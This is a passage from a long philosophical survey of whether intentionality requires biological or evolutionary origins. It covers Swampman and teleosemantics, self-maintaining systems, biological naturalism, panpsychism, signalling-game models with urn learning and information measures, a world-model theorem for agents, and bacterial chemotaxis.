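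David Papineau has defended two versions of the verdict on Swampman. The softer one is in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), which he wrote after a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople for meat. Papineau thought it clearly would not, although his theory seemed to leave them with no plans or projects to lose. He was equally troubled by the case of a silicon brain implant that forms by fluke in a laboratory overnight, because a patient whose lost beliefs it restored would have no reason to complain about its origin.

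He answered that we care about the role beliefs play in a person's life, and that in the actual world selected states play this role. An imaginary world in which something else plays it does not refute the theory, just as imagining a clear, drinkable liquid that is not H<sub>2</sub>O does not refute chemistry.

Peter Schulte objected that the comparison with water fails, because being made of H<sub>2</sub>O explains how water behaves, whereas the brain's present wiring, which Swampman has too, explains how a belief guides action. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, replies that the essence of a kind has to explain why its features keep occurring together. Representational systems in very different animals can recognise one thing from many cues, build complex representations from simpler ones and adjust their responses through conditioning. Animals did not inherit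 all these abilities from one ancestor. Papineau argues that the abilities occur together because selection repeatedly favoured animals that fitted their behaviour to their circumstances. He concludes that selection makes representation a kind, and that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent."

In both papers, Papineau relies on Swampman being imaginary. He accepts that if many Swamppeople really existed, the claim that beliefs are selected states would be false. This matters for machines, because discovering many unselected systems that did everything believers do would count against his theory. Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that a similar objection doesn't need an imaginary creature. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes a compromise in which content requires structures that persist for a reason that gives them a function. Swampman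 might then acquire thoughts once parts of him had persisted because of what they did.

A real Swampman is unlikely to form. Biologists told Millikan that one cannot make a large molecule such as haemoglobin by throwing its amino acids together at the right angles, because they won't stick. Making the molecule requires a long series of enzyme reactions in the right order.

### Systems that must keep themselves going

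The philosopher Hans Jonas found a basis for meaning in metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts by staying as it is, an organism lasts only by continually replacing its matter, and it dies if it stops. So it has needs, and things can be good or bad for it whatever its ancestors did. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas used this argument against engineers who thought feedback was enough for purpose. A homing torpedo corrects its course towards a ship, but it makes no difference to the torpedo whether it gets there.

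In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the organisation that such a system needs, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. The reactions inside a cell make its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. Varela later argued that such a system gives significance to its surroundings. Sugar, for example, becomes food only when there is a bacterium whose metabolism can use it.

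Self-production may not be enough for intentionality. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that a system either produces itself or doesn't, so the definition alone can't distinguish a system that is doing well from one that is doing badly. He added a requirement he called adaptivity, which means that the system must respond when it nears breakdown and move away from it.

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has tried to show how little chemistry this might take. In *Incomplete Nature* (2011) he describes a hypothetical system called an autogen. Its molecules speed up each other's production, and some of the products assemble into a shell. The shell keeps the molecules together, and if it breaks, the reactions start again and build a new one. If the shell weakens when the raw materials for these reactions stick to it, the autogen will tend to open where it can rebuild itself and stay closed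 elsewhere. Deacon treats the molecules on the shell as a very simple sign of what the surroundings are like. A useless molecule that stuck just as well would make the autogen open in the wrong place.

Critics can accept all of this and still deny that it amounts to content. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who are sympathetic to this tradition, hold that simple organisms are directed at things without representing them as being any particular way. A bacterium may be directed at sugar without having any state that is true or false.

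Mark Bickhard, an American philosopher and psychologist, replies that an organism can be in error without an observer or a history of selection to make it so. A candle flame helps to maintain itself, because its heat melts the wax and draws in fresh air, but it can do nothing different when the wax runs low. A bacterium can change what it does. It keeps swimming if the sugar is increasing and tumbles in a new direction if it isn't. When it keeps swimming, it in effect presupposes that this will help to keep it alive, which is false if it is swimming up a gradient of saccharin, which it cannot live on. Bickhard's account seems to provide the standard of error that content requires, but the content is thin, because nothing settles whether the bacterium was wrong about sugar, about energy or about its own prospects.

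To pass this test, an inorganic system would have to continue to exist only because of what it does, and change what it does when its existence is in danger. A laptop fails because people power and repair it, and it survives being switched off. A robot that finds its own electricity comes closer, but a flat battery doesn't destroy it. A chemical system like the autogen could pass without containing any living cells.

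### Van Hateren's fitness estimator

Most of these accounts are vague about how a need turns into a representation. van Hateren (2020), in *Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality*, proposes a definite mechanism. It works as follows:

1. At every moment an organism has a certain fitness, *f*, which is its tendency to survive and reproduce. A drought lowers *f* immediately.
2. Inside the organism is a process whose output, *x*, rises and falls roughly as *f* does.
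3. The organism is always making small random changes to itself, for example to its habits of behaviour, and *x* controls how fast it makes them.
4. When *x* is high, the changes are slow, so the organism stays close to a form that is doing well.
5. When *x* is low, the changes are fast. Many of them will be harmful, but a random search is better than keeping a form that will probably die.

In van Hateren's computer simulations of changing environments, organisms with this control outcompeted organisms that had the best possible fixed rate of change.

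He argues that *x* estimates *f* and is therefore, in a minimal sense, about it. The relation is one-way, because controlling the changes improves the organism's prospects only if *x* resembles *f*, whereas *f* gains no new effects from the resemblance. He distinguishes this from mere correlation, such as that between tree rings and years, because the rings do nothing for the tree by matching its age. In more complex organisms, parts of the internal process estimate parts of what determines fitness, such as food, mates and predators. These estimates can be wrong, as when an animal mistakes a bush for a predator.

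On this theory, Swampman has thoughts from the start, because in the same surroundings he has the same prospects as Davidson and the same internal estimate of them, and neither depends on the past. But an organism in a computer simulation has no intentionality, because nothing in a computer physically survives or reproduces. Van Hateren's own simulated organisms therefore had no intentionality, although he meant them to help explain how it evolved.

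The main weakness of the theory is that the process may not exist. Van Hateren calls it a conjecture with no independent evidence yet, though he thinks it plausible given what physiologists know. The theory also assigns intentionality only to processes that are running, which oddly implies that a sleeper's belief that Paris is in France is not about anything until she wakes up and thinks of it.

A machine would pass van Hateren's test if it could really perish and reproduce, and if it used an internal estimate of its prospects to control random changes to itself. Any program whose life and death are only simulated would fail, but a machine made of metal or silicon could pass, since nothing in the mechanism requires carbon.

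### Cells that rearrange themselves

The biologist Tecumseh Fitch looks for the basis of intentionality in the parts of the brain. In *Nano-intentionality*, Fitch (2008) points out that a eukaryotic cell, one with a nucleus, can rearrange its own material structure in response to damage, the location of nutrients, or other events. Amoebae and neurons both do this. He calls the capacity "nano-intentionality", a microscopic form of aboutness, and considers it intrinsic because the cell has it whether or not anyone interprets it. In his view, it evolved in the ordinary way, and no existing computer or computer component has it.

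It isn't obvious why rearrangement should count as aboutness. Some plastics close their own cracks, and nobody thinks they represent the damage. A defender of Fitch could reply that a cell's response is much more open-ended and depends on that cell's history. Experiments on learning in single cells bear on how far this is true. But even a flexible response can't misrepresent anything without a standard of correctness, and Fitch would probably have to borrow one from Millikan or Jonas.

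Another difficulty is the gap between a neuron that adjusts its branches and a person who thinks about Paris. Fitch claims only that the cells' capacity is a necessary building block for the person's. But the fact that our brains have this capacity is not enough to show that thought requires it, just as the fact that all vertebrate brains contain water is not enough to show that thought requires water.

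Fitch's criterion is at least easy to apply. An inorganic system would need components that rebuild their own physical structure to suit their individual circumstances. A program that changes its stored numbers as it learns would not qualify, because the chip stays the same, although a critic may ask why a physical change should count when a change in pattern alone does not. Engineers could in principle build components that do qualify, so the criterion separates brains from present machines but not necessarily from later ones.

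### Living tissue and its causal powers

John Searle's biological naturalism is the view that brains produce minds through their particular causal powers, much as stomachs digest food. In 1980 he published his main argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the ones that come in. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program would have nothing he lacks, so running the program wouldn't make it understand Chinese either.

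The usual objection is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle replied that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Many philosophers remain unpersuaded, because a person who carries out a program in his head might not share whatever understanding the program produces. Searle allowed that an artifact with the same causal powers as a brain could think, but he did not identify those powers, so his test cannot be applied in practice.

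In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the idea that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He argues against computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness whatever carries them out. Its supporters often ask us to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour would never change, and it is hard to believe that their consciousness would disappear somewhere along the way.

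Seth doubts that silicon parts could do everything neurons do. Neurons signal with nitric oxide, for example, which diffuses freely through cell membranes, so the silicon parts would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some of a neuron's electrical spikes also seem to protect it from harmful by-products of its own metabolism, so its signaling is not neatly separable from the processes that keep it alive. Conventional computers are designed to keep software separate from hardware, so the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine. Maintaining this separation takes energy because the hardware must constantly correct errors. Brains use very little energy, and Seth takes this as a sign that if they compute at all, their computations depend on the tissue that performs them.

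"Can only meat machines be conscious?", a 2025 article by the philosopher Ned Block, distinguishes a role from what realises it. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when struck, and in a wine glass a certain molecular structure realises it. Block argues that functionalists have assumed too quickly that consciousness depends on the role, when it might depend on the biological mechanism that realises the role. According to the podcast Mindscape, where he appeared in January 2026, he has long held that consciousness involves more than inputs and outputs.

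Critics have asked what makes life special. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, takes the view seriously but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth's article, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and unexpected abilities in very minimal systems, as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Kleiner's point seems especially damaging, because if what matters is continuous chemistry, or signals that depend on their material, an inorganic system could have it without being alive.

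An old argument also holds that simulating a brain should not produce a mind, since simulating a storm makes nobody wet. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. The question is then whether minds are more like rain or arithmetic. Seth can fairly answer that minds are like arithmetic only if they are computations, which is the point in dispute. He claims only to have made computational functionalism less plausible, not to have disproved it.

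Seth and Block are writing about consciousness, and their arguments don't extend easily to intentionality. A coin detector can mistake a slug for a quarter whether the detector is made of steel or plastic. Its intentionality is derived, but the example gives no reason to think that original intentionality would depend more on the material. If Seth's view is extended to intentionality, an inorganic system would have to be alive in some relevant sense. Seth allows that life need not be carbon-based, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. If Block's view is extended the same way, the system would need the right realiser, and nobody yet knows what that is.

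### Consciousness as the source of content

On phenomenal accounts, a state is about something because of what it is like to be in it. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued for this in 2002. On their view, the experience of seeing a red apple on a table already presents an apple on a table, rather than raw redness that must then be interpreted. A brain in a vat whose experiences had always been just like yours would also seem to see an apple on a table, but it would be mistaken. If so, it would have a state with content, although it had never encountered an apple.

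These accounts might also explain why our thoughts seem more definite than a frog's signal. On this view, people know they mean "plus" and not Kripke's "quus" because they experience the difference when they think. Critics reply that there may be no such experience, or that a feeling of meaning "plus" does not settle what answers the rule gives for sums nobody has considered.

A more serious problem for phenomenal accounts is that much of the mind is unconscious. People keep their beliefs in dreamless sleep, and psychologists explain vision using representations that nobody is ever aware of. Searle answered that an unconscious state has content only if it could become conscious. Millikan calls this dogmatic. She says that people in the nineteenth century thought unconscious thought was a contradiction, and gave up that view once they found states that were like thoughts in every other way.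 If there are relations just like ordinary aboutness except that nobody could become aware of them, she sees no reason not to call them intentional. Other defenders of phenomenal accounts say that unconscious states get their content from their connections with conscious ones, or that they have no content and psychologists only speak as if they did. The last answer is consistent, but it would deny content to much of what scientists now use content to explain.

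Teleosemanticists have a problem with consciousness too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers find it plausible that what a person experiences depends only on their present physical state. If so, Swampman has a sensation of red when he looks at a tomato. It presumably seems to him that something is red, and that seems to be a state with content. Dretske denied that experience depends only on the present, while Papineau and Neander deny that a conscious being must have genuine intentional states. Both answers are uncomfortable, because Dretske has to say that two physically identical brains could differ in whether they feel anything, and the others have to say that Swampman's visual experience presents nothing to him.

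An inorganic system would pass the phenomenal test only if it were conscious, and there is no agreed way to tell whether it is. Expert opinion doesn't help much because it is divided. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* reports a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100, but it also lists prominent theorists who think conscious AI is a far-off prospect at best. If a phenomenal account is true, a machine might go through any amount of selection, and repair and feed itself, and still have no thoughts.

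### Whether matter was ever wholly non-mental

All these accounts allow that minds arose from matter with no mental properties. Some philosophers, called panpsychists, think this is impossible. They use evolution as evidence that the basic constituents of matter have always had mental properties or something close to them.

In the 1870s, the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford argued that if we trace human ancestry back through simpler and simpler animals, we find no point at which consciousness could suddenly have begun. He also saw no sharp break between the first organisms and inorganic matter, so he concluded that something of the same sort as consciousness must be present there too. In 1878 he wrote that each molecule possessed "a small piece of mind-stuff". He did not think this gave molecules minds, which formed only when enough mind-stuff came together in the right way.

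This argument is weak as it stands, because a gradual change can still produce something new. A man can go bald, for example, even though no single lost hair makes the difference.

Thomas Nagel's version, from his 1979 essay "Panpsychism", does not depend on gradualness. It has four premises:

1. Organisms consist entirely of matter, and any matter at all could become part of one.
2. Mental states are real properties of organisms.
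3. Physical properties alone do not imply mental ones.
4. Every property of a complex thing follows from the properties of its parts and the way they fit together.

It follows that the parts of organisms have some nonphysical properties that give rise to mental states and, by the first premise, so does everything else. Nagel found this conclusion hard to believe, and he ranked panpsychism with the other hopeless-looking solutions to the mind-body problem. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he extended this reasoning to evolution, arguing that because it produced conscious animals, an account of it that mentions only physics and chemistry must leave something out.

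Galen Strawson defended the fourth premise in 2006. No single water molecule is liquid, but once we know how the molecules slide past one another, we can see why water flows. He argued that no similar explanation could show why matter without experience should begin to feel. If experience just appeared when the matter reached a certain arrangement, that would, in his view, be a brute fact of a kind found nowhere else in nature.

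Cautious emergentists reply that we may not know enough to see how matter produces experience. Vitalists once thought it equally inconceivable that lifeless chemicals could make a living thing, and biochemists gradually showed how they do. Strawson answers that life, unlike experience, was always a matter of structure and behaviour. Bolder emergentists, following the British philosopher C. D. Broad, accept emergence as a brute fact. They say there may be basic laws that link certain arrangements of matter to experience and, like other basic laws, have no explanation.

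They can also point out that panpsychists need something very like emergence too. William James objected in 1890 that a hundred separate feelings do not add up to a further feeling that includes them all. If tiny experiences in the particles can somehow produce a person's single point of view, it is not clear that Strawson has avoided the mystery.

The argument is mainly about experience, and it is much less convincing if we replace "experience" with "aboutness". Nagel's third premise then says that physical properties alone do not imply aboutness, which teleosemanticists and self-maintenance theorists dispute. They explain step by step how a state could come to be right or wrong in a world that had no such states before, much as molecules explain why water flows in Strawson's example. George Molnar argued in *Powers* (2003) that something like intentionality exists throughout nature, because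 a fragile vase is directed towards breaking even if it never breaks. But nothing is in error when the vase stays whole, so its fragility fails the test of misrepresentation.

Only someone who thinks that aboutness comes from experience has to apply the panpsychists' argument to both. The argument would then refute the premise that the early Earth held nothing mental, but it would not count against inorganic minds. By Nagel's first premise, the silicon in a circuit has the same hidden properties as the carbon in a brain and lacks, at most, the right arrangement.

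## Mathematical models of signals that acquire meaning

If a circuit lacks only the right arrangement of parts to have intentionality, it matters whether that arrangement could arise unplanned. Mathematical models can help because they describe what the parts of a system do, whatever the parts are made of. In the best-known models, signals start with no meaning and come to carry information as two players succeed or fail together.

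### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the signaling game in 1969. In the simplest version, the world is in one of two equally likely states, 1 or 2. A sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. A receiver, who sees only the signal, then does act 1 or act 2. Both players win if the act has the same number as the state, and otherwise both lose.

*Signals that make a Difference*, by Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, gives an example from the American Revolution. The sexton of Boston's North Church would hang one lantern in the steeple if the British army came by land and two if it came by sea, and Paul Revere would ride to warn the countryside. The opposite code would have worked just as well. Lewis's game also has two perfect codes, since A can go with state 1 and B with state 2, or the reverse.

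Revere and the sexton agreed on their code in advance, and Lewis also assumed rational players who already had thoughts about things. In his *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Peter Godfrey-Smith says this assumption is partly why Lewis's model had little influence on philosophers who wanted a scientific account of meaning. In 1996, the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that natural selection could replace the players' reasoning.

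Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, imagines a large population of senders and another of receivers, each following a fixed rule. The share *p* of senders who follow a given rule changes at the rate *p* × (the rule's average payoff − the population's average payoff). Suppose the senders are evenly divided between the two codes, but 60% of receivers follow the first. Senders who use the first code win 60% of the time and the others win 40%, so the first code spreads among senders. Receivers who follow it then win more often than the others, so it spreads among receivers too. From almost any starting mixture, the whole population ends up with one code. The same happens if Skyrms adds senders who ignore the state and receivers who ignore the signal, as long as the two states are equally likely.

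### Learning a code from urns

Two individuals can also learn a code by trial and error. The sender has an urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. The players choose by drawing a ball at random from the relevant urn and putting it back. If they win, each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn, and if they lose, they leave the urns unchanged.

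Four rounds might go as follows. The last four columns give the contents of each urn after the round.

| Round | State | Signal | Act | Result | Sender's urn 1 | Sender's urn 2 | Receiver's urn A | Receiver's urn B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 1 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | one 1, one 2 | one 1, one 2 |
| 1 | 2 | A | 2 | Win | 1 A, 1 B | 2 A, 1 B | one 1, two 2s | one 1, one 2 |
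| 2 | 1 | A | 2 | Loss | 1 A, 1 B | 2 A, 1 B | one 1, two 2s | one 1, one 2 |
| 3 | 1 | B | 1 | Win | 1 A, 2 B | 2 A, 1 B | one 1, two 2s | two 1s, one 2 |
| 4 | 2 | A | 2 | Win | 1 A, 2 B | 3 A, 1 B | one 1, three 2s | two 1s, one 2 |

The players' chance of winning a round has risen from 50% to about 59% on average (19/36 in state 1 and 31/48 in state 2). They have started to use A for state 2 and B for state 1, although neither knows there is a code to learn.

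Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, proved that this game always ends well. With probability 1, the share of rounds that the players win approaches 100% as they go on playing, and each of the two codes emerges with probability 1/2. Part of the reason lies in a formula for the chance of winning the next round. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of A and B balls in the sender's urn 1, and *c* and *d* the numbers in urn 2. The chance of winning is then

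1/2 + (*ad* − *bc*)² / 2*D*, where *D* = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*).

After the four rounds above, this gives 1/2 + 25/288, the 59% already found. The chance never falls below a half, and it equals a half only when *ad* = *bc*, which means that the sender's signals do not depend on the state. Game theorists call this babbling. The proof shows that babbling is unstable, because random draws keep disturbing the balance and learning on average increases any slight imbalance.

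The modeller decides what counts as winning, but the rules don't favour either code. The code is spontaneous in that respect, and would be just as spontaneous if the model used registers in a circuit instead of urns.

### When learning gets stuck

With more states, learning can end in a code that works only some of the time. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the urn game 1,000 times for each of several sizes, with a million rounds per run. He counted a run as a failure if the players' success rate was still below 80% at the end.

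| Equally likely states (with as many signals) | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

The failed runs with three states all had a success rate of about two-thirds. In a typical case, the sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 as synonyms for state 3, so the receiver has to guess when it gets signal 1. This is called partial pooling, and Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, explain why it can persist. Suppose the sender starts using signal 2 for state 2, as a perfect code would require. The receiver still responds to signal 2 with act 3, so the players always fail in state 2, and their success rate drops from two-thirds to a half. Neither player can improve the success rate alone. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved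 that for any number of states and signals, the players' expected payoff rises on average and converges, but the players may settle on an imperfect pattern like this.

A different problem arises when some states are more likely than others. If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores the signals and always does act 1 is right 90% of the time. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms shows that selection can then keep a population from communicating at all. If senders signal at random, a few receivers who begin to respond to signals will be right only half the time, so they will leave fewer offspring. Barrett found a similar effect in learning. With three equally likely states, 92 of 100 runs reached a perfect code. When one state occurred half the time, 42 did, and when it occurred 80% of the time, none did. In 37 of those last runs, the success rate was about 80%, which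 the players could have reached without any signals.

Small changes to the rules remove many of these failures. In the game with eight states, 41% of runs reached Barrett's highest band of success. When each win added two balls and each loss removed one, 89% did, because players could forget habits that only partly worked. Spare signals help too. With three states and five signals, none of 200 runs failed. In Skyrms's models of selection, about 4.7% of simulated populations with three equally likely states ended in partial pooling, but with a mutation rate of 0.1%, all of them reached a nearly perfect code. A rare state also matters more if mistakes about it do serious harm, as they do when a predator is near.

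In 1996, Skyrms called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty". He later wrote "I was wrong", but he still holds that signalling can often emerge without anyone's help. Even a perfect code in this game is much simpler than a language. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) uses similar urns to model messages made of several parts, and finds that standard learners coordinate their acts without retaining what each part means.

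### How much information a signal carries

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of the states. For a single state, the amount in bits is

log<sub>2</sub> [pr(state | signal) / pr(state)],

where pr(state | signal) is the probability of the state given that the sender has sent the signal. Suppose two states are equally likely, and signal A raises the probability of state 1 from 0.5 to 0.9. For state 1 the result is log<sub>2</sub> 1.8, or about 0.85 bits. State 2 has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1, so its result is log<sub>2</sub> 0.2, or about −2.32 bits. To find the information that A carries about the states overall, Skyrms averages these numbers, weighting each by the state's new probability: 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits. A signal that settled the matter completely would carry 1 bit.

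By this measure, signal A carried no information before the four rounds above and about 0.11 bits after them. In this sense, learning and selection can create information.

Information is not enough for successful communication, however. Skyrms notes that signals may carry as much information as possible about both the state and the act even if the receiver always does the wrong act. Calcott and colleagues raise a related problem with the example of a device that sends a signal to a motor and an exact copy down a wire that leads nowhere. The copy carries just as much information about what the motor will do, so an outside observer could use it to predict the device's behaviour. But the copy has no effect on the motor, and the device itself makes no use of it.

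### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, exclude such idle correlations by defining semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to continue existing. They test for this by scrambling the correlation between system and environment, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the system is less able to persist.

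They illustrate this with three cases. If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks are no more likely to have crumbled a year later. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would be in much the same condition an hour later. But a bird that remembers where it hid food is more likely to die within the year if someone moves it to a different forest. The bird's memory therefore contains semantic information, while the rock and the hurricane have hardly any.

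The amount of semantic information can be much smaller than the total correlation. Suppose food is equally likely to be in either of two places, and a system begins with 1 bit of information about which place has the food and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the scrambling that destroys the most information without harming the system. Here that scrambling destroys the 1,000 bits and leaves the 1 bit about food, so the system has 1 bit of semantic information.

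The definition applies to anything physical, including robots. It also ignores history, so Davidson's Swampman would presumably have as much semantic information as Davidson. Rovelli develops a related definition in *Meaning = Information + Evolution* (2016) and hopes to derive intentionality from it.

This is a definition, so it cannot prove that survival gives a state its meaning. To apply it, an investigator must decide where the system ends and its environment begins, what period to consider, and how to measure continued existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy, which roughly means that the system stays within a small range of its possible states. They admit that this doesn't guarantee that the system remains the same kind of thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They defend the focus on survival by arguing that a system must usually exist to achieve any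 other goal. That seems reasonable for animals, but a chess program can be very good at chess without doing anything to keep itself running.

### Competent agents and models of the world

A theorem about goals avoids this limitation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This model gives the probability that a given action in one state will lead to another given state.

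The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, and does not change over time.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent's choices involve no randomness. For every goal made of up to *n* successive steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

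The proof works by giving the agent choices. In a simplified example, a robot achieves its goal if it turns left and a sticky door then opens on at most six of its next ten pushes, or if it turns right and the door opens on at least seven. A competent robot will turn in whichever direction is more likely to succeed. By changing the required number of openings and noting when the robot switches direction, an investigator can estimate how likely the door is to open on each push.

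If the true probability of some transition is *P*, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.24 of the truth if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and within about 0.075 if it can handle 101. Agents that pursue longer goals therefore need better models, though those models may still leave out very rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent may need no model if its goals concern only what happens immediately after its next action, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a simple thermostat to contain a model of the world.

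The proof does not depend on how the agent came about or what it is made of. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to randomness and to environments the agent can only partly observe.

The theorem shows that someone who knows how the agent would act in every situation, for every goal, can work out the probabilities. It does not show that any particular state inside the agent stands for the door. A table listing the right action for every case would satisfy the theorem, and many people would doubt that such a table had beliefs about doors.

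### Whether such signals can be false

The main objection to all these results is that a state could carry information, and be useful, without being able to misrepresent anything. Skyrms tried to answer this objection for signals. In his account, a signal's content rules out the states of the world whose probability the signal reduces to zero. If an alarm call leaves only eagles and leopards possible, it means there is an eagle or a leopard.

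In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch proves that propositional content, as Skyrms defines it, can never be false. A false signal would have to be sent in a state that it rules out. But Skyrms takes the probabilities to be actual frequencies, so a signal rules out a state only if nobody ever sends it in that state. Vervet monkeys, for example, sometimes give the leopard call when they see a cheetah, so on Skyrms's account the call does not rule out cheetahs and isn't a mistake. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account has the same problem. They identify the content of a system's state with the probabilities of the environment's states given that the system is in that state, and any environmental state in which the system's state actually occurs will have a probability above zero.

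Birch's solution is to ask what information the signal would carry if the players used the nearest perfect code. A rare misuse of the signal then counts as a mistake, because it would not happen under that code.

Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, accept that a signal's meaning can differ from the information it carries, and offer another solution to the disjunction problem. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. If the flash meant whatever it was correlated with, it would be true even when a predator sent it. Skyrms and Barrett propose to determine a signal's meaning only from situations in which sender and receiver want the same outcome. In those situations, the flash is correlated with the presence of a receptive *Photinus* female, so that is what it means, and the predator's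 flash is false. They add that their proposal does not assign any meaning where sender and receiver never have a common interest.

They also object to Birch's solution. When learning gets stuck in partial pooling, the nearest perfect code may use a signal for state 2 that the players send only in state 3, and it would be odd to say that the signal meant state 2.

Teleosemanticists reply that usefulness supplies the missing standard if it explains why the receiver responds as it does. In one of Barrett's successful runs with three states, A, B and C, the players came to use signal 2 for state B, but the sender's urn for state C still held 20 balls for signal 2 among more than 333,000. When the state is C, the sender will therefore send signal 2 about six times in 100,000, and the receiver will almost certainly do act B and fail. On Skyrms's original account, signal 2 has no content, because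 it doesn't completely rule out any state. But act B became the usual response to signal 2 because it succeeded when the state was B. If Papineau's analysis of the eagle call applies to learning as well as to natural selection, signal 2 means state B, and it is false when the state is C.

The two sides are close in practice. Godfrey-Smith, who has revised Millikan's theory, asks why selection keeps a signal in use now, rather than why it first evolved. He and two colleagues score each state by how much the sender and the receiver gain from signalling in it. According to Skyrms and Barrett, this method gives the firefly's flash the same meaning as their own method does, because the sender and the male both gain from his approach only when the sender is a receptive *Photinus* female.

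A teleosemanticist could treat a competent agent's world model similarly. If training favoured certain internal states because they matched the environment, those states would be false when they failed to match it. The theorem cannot establish this, because it also applies to an agent that formed by accident, without training.

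## Experiments on sensing and learning in single cells

Evolution has already determined what a living cell can sense and what counts as success for it, whereas in a signalling model the modeller chooses both. Experiments can show what the cell responds to, how long traces of past events last in it, and what it does when a signal is misleading. Because single cells have no nerves, these experiments also help to show how simple a system can be and still sense and learn.

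### How bacteria climb a chemical gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by swimming in fairly straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that leave it pointing in a roughly random direction. It compares the present concentration of a sugar with that of a few seconds ago, because at about two thousandths of a millimetre long it is too short to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably. When the concentration is rising, the next tumble comes later, so runs towards food last longer than runs away from it.

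In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*, detects changes in concentration over time. They rapidly mixed swimming cells into a solution containing more of an attractive chemical. The concentration was then the same everywhere, but the cells swam smoothly for a while, as if climbing a gradient. When the mixing lowered the concentration, they tumbled constantly. In 1986, Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg gave *E. coli* short pulses of attractant and found that the cell in effect compares the concentration over the last second with the concentration over the three seconds before it.

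The comparison needs only a few chemical reactions:

1. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme whose activity, *A*, makes the cell tumble.
2. When an attractive chemical binds to the receptors, *A* falls below its usual level, *A*<sub>0</sub>, and the cell keeps running.
3. Other enzymes then slowly attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which raises *A* again. In a simple model, the number of tags changes at the rate *k*(*A*<sub>0</sub> − *A*), where *k* is a constant.
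4. The number of tags settles only when *A* has returned to *A*<sub>0</sub>. The cell therefore tumbles at its usual rate in any steady concentration, high or low, and makes longer runs only when the concentration has recently risen.

The tags act as a memory, because their number depends on the concentration over the last few seconds. It is harder to say what this memory is about. When Macnab and Koshland had just mixed *Salmonella* into a richer solution, the cells' state was true if it meant that the concentration had risen, but false if it meant that there was more food ahead. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that mutant *E. coli* that cannot metabolise the sugar galactose still swim towards it, and whether that is a mistake depends on whether the signal is about food or about galactose. The frog's signal raised the same difficulty, and chemotaxis, as this kind of movement is called, gives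 no new way to resolve it. But bacteria breed quickly, so experimenters can change how useful a signal is to them and see how they evolve.

### Cues that predict a later event

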